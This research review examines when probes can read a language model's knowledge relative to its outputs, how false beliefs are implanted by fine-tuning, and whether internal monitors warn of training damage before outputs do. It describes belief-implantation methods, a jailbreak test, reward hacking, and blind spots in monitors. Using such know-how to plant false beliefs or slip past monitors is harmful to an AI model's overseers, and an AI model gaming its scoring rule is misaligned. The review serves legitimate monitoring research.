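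The paper's direct evidence for this hypothesis is fairly weak. In 2,913 news articles with labeled events, two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a merger fell through would count as false, so the result may be little evidence that false claims cluster. The hypothesis still seems plausible, and the experiments don't depend on the news data.

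Each training example had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. If the subjects were countries and the attributes were capitals, a true example would be "Australia, Canberra, France, Paris." Both attributes were correct with probability $\rho$. Otherwise both were random, as in "Australia, Lima, France, Oslo." The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a $\rho$ of 0.99, so about one example in a hundred was false.

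Consider a model that has just read "Australia, Lima, France." If it has registered that Lima is wrong, it should spread its probability over all the attributes. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give Paris about 99% every time and take a large penalty on the rare false examples. When there are many attributes, the average saving from tracking truth approaches

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

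bits per prediction. This is a full bit when half the examples are false but only about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is. So the model gains much more from learning the facts than from tracking whether the text is true, and one would expect it to learn the facts first.

A model with a single layer memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and it predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true examples. It also predicted the memorized attribute even when the first pair was false and that prediction no longer made sense. A linear probe could not separate true from false examples until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the memorized attribute in false examples.

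The researchers explain the truth direction with a simplified model whose weights they could analyze. When it reads a subject, it adds the memorized attribute to the activation and subtracts the subject. When it reads an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. With all the weights set to 1, the two statements about Australia leave

$$\text{Canberra:}\quad (\text{Canberra} - \text{Australia}) + (\text{Australia} - \text{Canberra}) = 0$$

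$$\text{Lima:}\quad (\text{Canberra} - \text{Australia}) + (\text{Peru} - \text{Lima})$$

Everything cancels for the true statement. The false one leaves four perpendicular vectors of length 1, with a combined length of 2.

The model then rescales each activation to a standard length. If the rest of the activation is the same for both statements and has length 1, rescaling leaves that part at length 1 for the true statement but shrinks it to $1/\sqrt{5}$ (about 0.45) for the false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the model less confident after a false statement, because it shrinks the logits of the next prediction. The same step therefore makes truth readable and lets the model use it, which may be why the two appeared together. In the one-layer model trained on the full task, a probe also succeeded only after the rescaling step.

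What is "readable" from a model's activations could be the answer to a question or whether a statement is true. The answer can't become readable later than the model can give it. Whenever the model's top prediction is the right answer, its output layer has decoded that answer from the last activation with a linear calculation, and a probe could use the same weights. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the activations indicate that a statement is true, and found that this signal appeared long after the model could recall the facts.

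The signal also depended on the training data. It still formed when only one example in a thousand was false, though it took longer. When every example was true, the model memorized the facts but a probe found no truth direction, so failing to find one is poor evidence that a model lacks the facts. The simplified model did form a truth direction when every example was true, but its attention was fixed. A model that can learn where to attend may ignore the first pair when that pair never helps.

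### The same test on larger models

Transformers with 2 to 9 layers, trained on simple English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, also memorized first and separated true from false later. In a one-layer version, probe accuracy rose, dipped and rose again during normal training, so someone monitoring the model for damage could easily have mistaken the dip for a warning.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for signs of the same behavior in Llama 3 8B. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable when a question followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the activations along the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. So this model appears to use something like a truth signal, at least when the text before a question is misleading.

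Their most relevant test covers 15 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. At each checkpoint they measured how often the model's top prediction completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the surrounding statements were true. They also measured how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones, as a difference in entropy. A selection of the results:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false statements |
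|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

They see an echo of the two phases here, though a more gradual one. The numbers look much more like a single phase.

Recall had reached 50% of its final value at step 5,000 and 75% at step 20,000. At the same steps, the probe's rise above chance was 45% and 77% complete, so the two improved at almost the same rate. The model was already reacting to false statements at step 3,000, when the probe was still weak.

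The probe curve is also noisy. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.783 while recall rose slightly. By the last checkpoint, AUROC was back at 0.831. An alarm set to trigger when AUROC drops by 0.05 would have gone off during a healthy training run.

### Reading, steering and reporting

Some studies of broader concepts seem to show a longer gap between when a concept becomes readable and when the model can use it. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes at 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The probes separated true from false answers, toxic from harmless statements, and three other pairs of opposites. Their accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated with little further gain.

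One of the probes tested little understanding, since it only had to detect sentences in which some letters had changed case, which is visible in the input. More importantly, Qian and colleagues did not track the model's own answers at the same checkpoints, so their curves show that knowledge becomes readable early, but not that it becomes readable before the model can use it.

They did show that a direction can stay useful through later training. They took a difference-of-means direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction taken from the chat model itself. This is encouraging for applying one probe to many checkpoints, but it doesn't show that the halfway checkpoint could have used the direction.

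She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested steering on training checkpoints of Crystal, another open 7-billion-parameter model. They briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogue, found a direction for anger from pairs of short scenarios, and added it to the activations. ChatGPT then rated how angry the responses were. Steering had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which its effect grew sharply.

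She and colleagues say that a model can represent a concept well before anyone can steer it, but their results support only the narrower claim that the model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering worked. The anger direction looked like noise until about 48% of training and became strong in the upper layers only after 68%, around the time steering began to work. In this case, the model could use the concept before it was readable, and the concept became readable and steerable at roughly the same time.

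Even that order is uncertain. The researchers found the direction without labels, by taking the main axis along which the paired activations differed, and a labeled probe might have detected anger sooner. They also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, which may have been poorly suited to the earlier checkpoints if activations grew during training.

The clearest lead comes from an unusual task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which injected an artificial signal into a model's activations and asked the model where it was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe on a 32-billion-parameter model found the location 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

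So the model contained the information long before it could report it. But the researchers had supplied that information, and the network only had to pass it along. Even before training, a probe found the location 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. A fact about Australia is different because an untrained network contains no information about Australia.

### Facts that a model can state but not combine

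A model may also be able to state a fact but not use it in a longer task. Pengmei and colleagues trained their small models on an invented database of 1,000 entities with attributes such as height. The training data included every individual fact, but it included questions that combined facts for only 90% of the entities. The test questions combined facts about the other 10%, which had appeared in training only as individual facts.

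When sorting three of these entities, a model trained to answer directly scored 18%, although it scored 100% on entities from its training questions. A model trained to write out the values first scored 92%. In a harder task, models had to find the one entity that met several conditions. They could list the candidates for each condition perfectly but named the entity common to all the lists only about 1% of the time.

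The form of training also affected how soon a model could use its facts. In one version of a comparison task, a model that wrote out the values before answering reached half of its final accuracy after about 16,000 steps, while a model that answered directly took about 120,000 steps and leveled off at a lower accuracy.

Pengmei and colleagues describe two probes. A fact probe reads an entity's value at the point where the entity appears in the question, and an answer probe reads the final answer at the end of the question. Plotting both over training would show how long a fact is readable before the model can use it to answer, but they report results only for the answer probe.

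The models' written work hints at what the missing comparison might show. Accuracy on the written values rose faster than accuracy on the final answers, which would be expected if the models learned to retrieve facts before they learned to combine them. But for part of training, the models also gave many correct answers after writing incorrect steps, apparently using shortcuts that didn't rely on those steps.

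### One fact in six formats

"Use" is hard to define because a model may be able to use a fact in one kind of question and not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. They asked for each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. A format counts as usable here once the model can retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it, and the formats became usable at very different times.

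| Format | When it became usable |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | Step 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | Step 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | Step 85,000 |
| Choosing the correct option | Step 99,000 |
| Choosing the incorrect option | Step 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | After the long-document stage |

If all six formats drew on one store of facts, a fact that the model could retrieve in any format should be available in every other usable format. Elhelo and colleagues write $E(f,t)$ for the first checkpoint at which the model retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$. A single store would imply

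$$E(f,t) \le \max\bigl(E(f,\text{any other format}),\; E(t)\bigr)$$

where $E(t)$ is the checkpoint at which the format becomes usable. Suppose the model first completes "The capital city of Australia is" with "Canberra" at step 80,000. It should then pick Canberra from a list of options by step 99,000. If it manages this only at step 300,000, the prediction has failed.

The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and for 50.3% in a similar test of a 32-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the failure rate stayed near 50% when the researchers loosened or tightened the standard for counting a fact as retrieved.

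These failures don't prove that the model stores each fact several times. A format counts as usable even when the model may still be unable to access three-quarters of the facts in it, so the definition makes some failures almost inevitable. The model could also store each fact only once but with varying strength, so that it can recognize an answer it stored weakly but not produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that the model could complete in a sentence were available in other formats on time in 62 to 94% of cases. Facts that it could only pick from options carried over to formats other than true-false judgment in just 3 to 42% of cases.

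A bias toward one answer could also explain part of the long delay in the true-false format, because Elhelo and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct response over true and false statements. Such a bias made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything.

The stronger evidence for separate storage comes from experiments on the models' components. In four finished models, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads and neurons that a model needed for one fact in one format. In an example about countries' official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy by 29 to 89% in the target format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they replaced the country's name with meaningless letters, restoring only the selected components' original activity recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy.

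The search was designed to find separable parts, because it favored sets that left the other formats alone. It could still have found none, so its success across models and kinds of fact is informative. But the sets may contain the route from a shared fact to a particular kind of answer, rather than separate copies of the fact. The researchers acknowledge that other components may contribute too. Written reasoning seems to use several routes. In one experiment with Gemma 2 9B, when the components for the target format were switched off, direct answers lost 20 to 72% of their accuracy, while reasoned answers lost only 12 to 30%.

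A claim that a checkpoint "knows that Canberra is the capital" should specify the question format and whether the evidence came from an output or a probe. If a probe first detected the fact at step 80,000, that would be late compared with sentence completion but very early compared with true-false judgment. Monitoring should therefore compare the probe with outputs in several formats, including the one users depend on. Otherwise, the probe may seem to detect knowledge early only because it was compared with a format the model learns late.

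### Why damage may follow a different order

There is good evidence that knowledge becomes readable inside a model before the model can use it in cases where researchers supply the information or know the finished algorithm. For ordinary facts, none of these studies measured both the internal margin between a correct and an incorrect answer and the output margin for the same facts. That measurement could still show that knowledge becomes readable first, although the truth probes, which come closest to it, do not.

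Even if a probe clearly detects facts before the model can use them during learning, it would not necessarily give early warning of damage. Suppose a fact's strength can range from 0 to 10, a probe can detect it above 2, and the model can answer with it above 5. As the fact grows stronger, the probe succeeds first. If damage then weakens the fact from 10 toward 0, the model stops answering correctly at 5, but the probe is more sensitive and keeps detecting the fact until 2. The internal margin would shrink before the probe fails, but the output margin might shrink just as soon.

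The argument works better for an incorrect answer that is growing stronger. A sensitive probe might detect "Sydney" while the model still answers "Canberra", just as it might detect a new fact before the model can use it. This suggests that a monitor should track the incorrect answer separately, as well as checking whether the correct one is still readable.

Damage can also disrupt one way of retrieving a fact without removing the fact itself. Fine-tuning might make a model worse at answering open questions while a probe fitted to true and false statements shows no change. The probe would then miss the damage, and the order in which the model first learned the formats doesn't rule this out.

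Finally, the false examples in the one-layer experiment had random attributes, so no single wrong answer appeared often enough to compete with the right one. The model lowered its probability for the memorized answer because the text was unreliable, not because it had forgotten the answer. Training that repeats the same wrong answer gives the model a specific alternative to learn, so its effects on the activations need to be tested separately.

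## What happens inside a model trained on incorrect answers?

Du and colleagues' explanation for the early rise in ECE assumes that a model can hold both a correct and an incorrect answer while the incorrect one grows stronger. Several researchers have deliberately trained models on falsehoods, which allows a more direct test. Their results suggest that both answers can persist, and that the one the model gives often depends on the context. Truth probes have also classified a newly taught falsehood as true and the original fact as false. But these studies mostly examine models before and after training, so they provide little evidence about how the change happens.

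### Correct and incorrect solutions in the same training data

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one version and coherent in the other, meaning that a single false rule produced the error on every problem of the same type.

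The usual test for whether a model prefers the truth is pairwise: does it give the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one? A model can pass this test without preferring the truth at all. Suppose it has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem. If the error can take 12 forms, the model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each incorrect one about 0.04. The correct solution wins easily, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every error that could have occurred. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible errors, the correct share is

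$$s = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + \dots + p_n}$$

For the model in this example, the share is exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error can take. Any preference for the truth must raise the share above 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: correct share | Coherent errors: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
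| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the largest of these models, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, 9 points above 50%. In the pairwise test, the result was 37 points above 50%, about four times the margin.

Small models also assign probability to wrong answers they have never seen, so the low shares in the smaller models don't mean that they prefer errors. In a related experiment with no errors in the training data, the smallest model still gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of problems, models began to favor correct answers at 12 million parameters, so the size at which this happens depends on the data.

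Models of every size did not favor correct solutions over coherent errors. (The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable.) This is unsurprising given the training objective. As with the texts that disagree about Australia's capital, a model does best by matching how often each answer appears, whichever one is true. It can learn a false rule once and apply it to every problem, as it does with the correct rule, but it would have to memorize random errors one by one.

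Krestnikov originally expected models to filter out errors more strongly when the errors take more information to describe. Two experiments designed to show this effect did not find it. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the smallest model's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at about 48%. In the other, false rules that required the model to store more numbers did not lose more probability.

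Predictability seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against coherent ones. It fell to 43 to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. This result is ambiguous, because the share can also fall if the model assigns less probability to the correct answer in general. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the training data. Coherence doesn't guarantee that an error persists, either. A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct share at 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model.

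These results matter for models that train on their own output, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. A model's own mistakes are probably more like coherent errors than random ones, since the same misunderstanding will tend to produce the same mistake on similar problems. If so, further training would do little to filter them out, and the balance would depend mostly on how common they are. When 60% of the solutions contained coherent errors, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.)

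All these measurements come from output probabilities. They show that a model can keep both answers available, but not whether its activations distinguish the true answer from the false one.

### Teaching a model a false fact

Researchers can look for that distinction by teaching a false alternative to a model that already knows a fact. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. They had a language model turn this description into many kinds of documents that might appear online, then fine-tuned a second model on about 40,000 of them.

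The false claims ranged from altered news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. After fine-tuning, the models gave answers consistent with most of them. But when models were given descriptions of both the true and false versions and had to reason about which was true, they rejected the less plausible false claims more often. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem after fine-tuning, but identified the inverse square law as correct when shown both, so it had not lost the original fact.

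Other original answers were harder to recover. Wang and colleagues taught the same model incorrect instructions for several dangerous tasks, then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. The model still almost always gave the incorrect instructions.

They also fitted a difference-of-means truth probe to correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. Its accuracy averaged 0.95 on two other datasets of simple statements. When they applied it to the fine-tuned models, it generally scored the implanted claim above the original fact, so the internal margin had changed sign. The probe also classified many statements of the original fact as false. By then the models' answers had changed too, so the result can't show whether the answers or the internal margin changed first.

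### Does the model still represent the claim as false?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) followed up with a stricter test. They fitted a standard truth probe to ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had each learned one false claim. A claim counted as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

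For the stricter test, they taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false and 20 true claims together. They used these claims and 20 others they had not implanted to fit a probe that separates true from false statements. Each time, they fitted the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. They call this an adversarial probe because it searches for any direction that exposes implanted falsehoods, even one an ordinary truth probe would miss.

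| Kind of false claim | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly read as true | Missed all of them |
| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly read as true | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly read as true | Detected as false |
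| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not read as true | Detected as false |

For technical and obvious errors, the model's activations still differed between false and true claims after training. For the most plausible false claims, the probe found no difference. The model had never learned the true version of events after the training data ends, so the lack of a difference for those events is not evidence that the true version had disappeared.

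When a standard probe classifies a false claim as true and the original fact as false, that result alone doesn't show that training has removed the fact. Slocum and colleagues also tried to convince the model of each false claim with a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The probe mostly gave the same result, even though a prompt doesn't change any weights and so must have left the original fact intact. The prompted models also often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe may only show which claim the model is treating as true in the current context.

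The fine-tuned models held to their claims much more firmly, except for some of the obvious errors. Even telling them they had just been trained on something false made only a slight difference. The original answer still sometimes appeared. After training on the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

Detection by the adversarial probe also does not prove that a model disbelieves a claim. When Slocum and colleagues decomposed one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may therefore have detected traces of the documents' style in what the model learned from them.

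### False facts in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of doubt inside a model as it answered. They used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a middle layer's activation would affect the final output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's readout, whether or not the model wrote them.

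These words appeared much more strongly in the original Qwen3-8B when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In a model fine-tuned on documents about a particular claim, this increase disappeared for that claim but remained for other falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered about 1,000 facts, and each document came with its relevant fact in the tag. The model learned to act on tagged claims it had not seen in training, and the lens showed almost no sign that it registered them as false. At the learning rate they chose, the model asserted the false claims without the tag no more often than it had before training. The same weights could therefore produce either answer, depending on the prompt.

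These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues. Their truth probe mostly classified false claims in a prompt as true, while the lens showed that an untrained model registered them as false. The models and prompts were different, and Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim. The two methods may also measure different things. The truth probe compares a claim's activations with those of ordinary true and false statements, whereas the lens detects words about falsity. Neither directly measures how strongly the original answer is still represented.

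Fine-tuning on one claim also made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. The damage from narrow training can spread, as it does with harmful traits, so a monitor's reference questions may be affected even if they are unrelated to the training data.

### Which facts does a model gain or lose?

Some facts are much easier to teach than others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match 800 medical terms with their catalog codes, such as "ataxia" with HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code. This test uses the model's outputs, unlike a probe, which reads hidden knowledge from activations.

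The model got 2.8% of the codes right before training and had learned 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. It learned codes it had latent knowledge of in an average of 2.9 passes, and the others in 11.4. It learned fastest when at least 10% of the samples were already correct.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a fact. Having it multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.7, after they accounted for how common the term and code were. However, this ranking depends on the units. The next strongest predictor, the number of diseases linked to a term in a medical database, multiplied the rate by 2.4 for each standard deviation, so a difference of two standard deviations would multiply it by about 5.9.

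Latent knowledge did not predict which known facts the model would lose. To study losses, the researchers fine-tuned the model on codes from a second catalog, for genes. Before this fine-tuning, the model answered correctly for 43 of the codes they tested. It was more likely to lose the 21 that were not in the training data than the 22 that were. These are small numbers, and the measure could hardly have predicted the losses anyway. A code that the model gives as its default answer will almost always appear at least once in 50 sampled answers, so nearly all 43 would count as latent knowledge. The share of sampled answers that are correct, or an internal margin, might predict losses better because it can still vary among facts that the model gets right.

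If errors follow the same pattern, a model should learn a wrong answer faster if it already gives that answer occasionally than if it never does. A developer could then sample answers before fine-tuning to find the errors that most need monitoring. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained only on correct codes, so they did not test this, but it would fit the finding that plausible falsehoods are easier to implant.

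The amount of repetition also matters, and its effect may be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the biographical facts when biographies were 30% of the data, but about 80% of them when biographies were 40%. Below such a threshold, the model might not be gradually learning an answer that a probe could detect.

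By contrast, *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that very little exposure to errors was enough to reverse a model's answers about established facts. The study continued a model's pretraining on plausible errors written in several styles, from social media posts to academic text. The two results may be compatible, because a handful of false facts takes up very little of a small model's limited capacity, while more than a million biographies compete with the web text for that capacity.

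### A probe for "incorrect" may detect "recent"

Activations also carry information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in turn. Each contained facts about different famous people, with random strings in place of their names so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. They then recorded activations for new questions about the same people and averaged the activations for each dataset. Along one direction, the six averages lay exactly in the order of training.

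A linear probe could tell people in the first dataset from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for people whose activations were not used to fit it. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier dataset again, that dataset moved to the recent end. After another 30 passes over all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in activation size or model confidence did not fully explain the effect.

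A probe fitted to detect newly learned errors may detect only that they are new. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and similar errors, then fits a probe to separate them from true statements that the model learned in pretraining. The model learned all the false statements more recently than the true ones, so a probe that detects only recency would separate them perfectly. It would also flag newly learned correct facts as errors.

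To keep a probe from treating signs of recent learning as signs of falsehood, its training data can include true statements that the model learned as recently as the false ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims alongside 20 false ones for this purpose. When they left the true claims out of the probe's training data, the probe more easily detected false claims about events before the model's training cutoff. Some of that improvement probably came from detecting that a claim was recent or came from a synthetic document, rather than that it was false.

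The problem may be smaller when a new error concerns a familiar subject. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe was then only about 60% accurate at identifying the stage in which a question had appeared, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. Canberra and Sydney would be answers to the same question about Australia, so that example is closer to this experiment than to the one with separate groups of people. But neither experiment included contradictory answers, which the researchers left to future work.

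### Coexistence, replacement and context

The evidence that correct and false knowledge coexist is strongest when the false claim contradicts much of what the model knows. A model that has learned the inverse cube law can still identify the correct law when shown both, and an adversarial probe can still tell that such claims are false. For plausible claims about events the model knew of, the false claim is more likely to have replaced the original knowledge, since the probe missed three of the five. A more complex probe or a different prompt might still recover the original.

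One possible reason for the difference is that many other facts about physics and astronomy support the inverse square law. Far fewer facts are connected to a golfer's decision in 2022, so a few thousand documents might be enough to overwrite what the model learned about it.

In either case, the internal margin between the original and implanted answers depends on context. If a monitor measures it with only one prompt, the margin may favor the implanted answer even though it would still favor the original with another prompt. It would be safer to measure the margin in several contexts, including one that gives the model both answers and one that gives it neither.

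None of these studies tracked the internal strength of both the correct and incorrect answers over successive checkpoints. *Layer of Truth* fitted probes before and after training, so it measured only two points in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined activations after every stage, but their datasets did not contradict one another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested their model after every pass through the data, but they examined only its answers.

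The missing experiment would not be especially difficult, since Wang and colleagues have released their code. A researcher could save checkpoints while a model learns a false claim, then apply the same truth probe to the original and false claims at each checkpoint. Measuring the output margin as well would show whether the internal margin starts to shrink before the output margin does.

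## Have internal signals given earlier warning than outputs?

No one has done that experiment yet, but researchers have compared internal signals with output measures for other kinds of training damage. The internal signals detected the damage very well. However, in the two studies that timed them from checkpoint to checkpoint, they rarely detected it before the outputs changed. The more encouraging results mostly come from comparing finished models trained on different amounts of bad data, which can't show that a signal came first.

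### What counts as a warning

The onset of damage is the training step at which it first shows in a chosen output measure. The alarm time is the step at which a signal first crosses its threshold. Lead time is the difference between them:

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

A positive lead means that the alarm came first.

The onset depends on the rule that defines it, so researchers should fix the rule before they look at the signal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the rule that scores its answers. It defines the onset as the first step at which the model's score exceeds a cleaner estimate of quality by a set amount and a shortcut has become common among its high-scoring answers. It tries 12 pairs of cutoffs and uses the most frequent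 onset, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

An early alarm is not useful if it also goes off in healthy runs. To measure false alarms fairly, researchers need healthy runs that they did not use to set the threshold. Du and colleagues reported precision and recall for their ECE alarm, but not how often it would go off in runs without synthetic data. The internal signal must also beat the best output measure that takes little compute, at the same false alarm rate.

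This invented example has three damaged runs and three healthy ones. The table shows the step at which each measure first triggered an alarm.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Healthy runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of damage | 400 | 500 | 600 | – |
| Signal A | 450 | 520 | 640 | 0 of 3 |
| Signal B | 390 | 480 | 570 | 0 of 3 |
| Output measure | 380 | 470 | 560 | 0 of 3 |

Signal A goes off in every damaged run and in no healthy one, so it separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its leads are −50, −20 and −40 steps, which means that each alarm comes after the failure. Signal B gives 10 to 30 steps of warning, but a developer who already tracks the output measure would have known 10 steps sooner each time. A signal that went off at step 100 of every run would have the longest leads of all, but it would be useless because it would also go off in healthy runs.

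### A perfect detector with no warning

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, found a real case of Signal A. They followed a single response as a finished model wrote it, rather than a model during training, but the problem of measuring a warning is the same.

They studied a failure called repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop until it reaches the length limit. They sampled responses from three models (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), 10 for each of 3,630 prompts, and marked the first token of the first loop as the onset. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm.

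One of the monitors uses only length, raising an alarm when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every looping response reaches that limit and few healthy ones do, so the monitor's AUROC was about 0.999 for all three models. But in Apertus, the median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop had begun.

Linear probes had almost the same AUROC but behaved very differently. These are the results for probes that read the models' unmodified activations, compared with alarms placed at random:

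| Model | Probe alarms that came before the onset | Random alarms before the onset | Probe's median alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing among probes. Across 27 probes, AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with how much of the text just before the onset each probe flagged.

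In two of the three models, an internal signal gave a warning that the outputs did not. A monitor based on the model's recent uncertainty fired before the onset in only 11% of the Apertus loops it detected, and its median alarm came 536 tokens after the onset. A late alarm is expected, because a model becomes unusually sure of its next token only after the text has started to repeat.

The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because De Negri and colleagues trained them to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before a loop began, while the output monitors were fixed formulas with a few tuned settings. A predictor trained on the same token probabilities, with the same target, would be a harder test. The probes may also have picked up on response length, since most healthy responses in Apertus and Llama had ended by the point where loops typically began. On prompts from new sources, the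 share of early alarms for Llama fell from 59% to 20%. The study did not measure calibration error, which is an average over many answers and has no obvious meaning for one unfinished response.

### When damage raises the rank of activations

The most careful test during training comes from Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. It uses no truth labels. Instead it tracks the rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. One common measure, RankMe, is calculated from the singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

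$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four directions have equal singular values, RankMe is 4. If one of the four has 97% of the sum of the singular values and the others have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

In earlier work on image models, failing representations tended to collapse onto a few directions, so developers learned to treat a falling rank as a warning. Wang tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 numbers, by fine-tuning it in ways meant to damage it. One way was to train it repeatedly on the same eight examples. After 1,000 steps, the model's loss on held-out text (the average penalty $-\log p$ per token) was 4.43, 75% higher than the 2.53 of a healthy run. But its rank, as measured by RankMe, had risen from about 813 to 878, and a related measure had nearly doubled. Monitoring only for a falling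 rank would therefore have led developers to rate the worst model as the healthiest.

Training at 15 times the normal learning rate, which makes each update that much larger, had a different effect. RankMe fell in all three runs when Wang subtracted the average activation first, as in the figures above. It rose in two of the three under its original definition, which doesn't subtract the average. Whether damage raises or lowers the rank therefore depends on the kind of damage and on whether the average is subtracted, which researchers rarely report.

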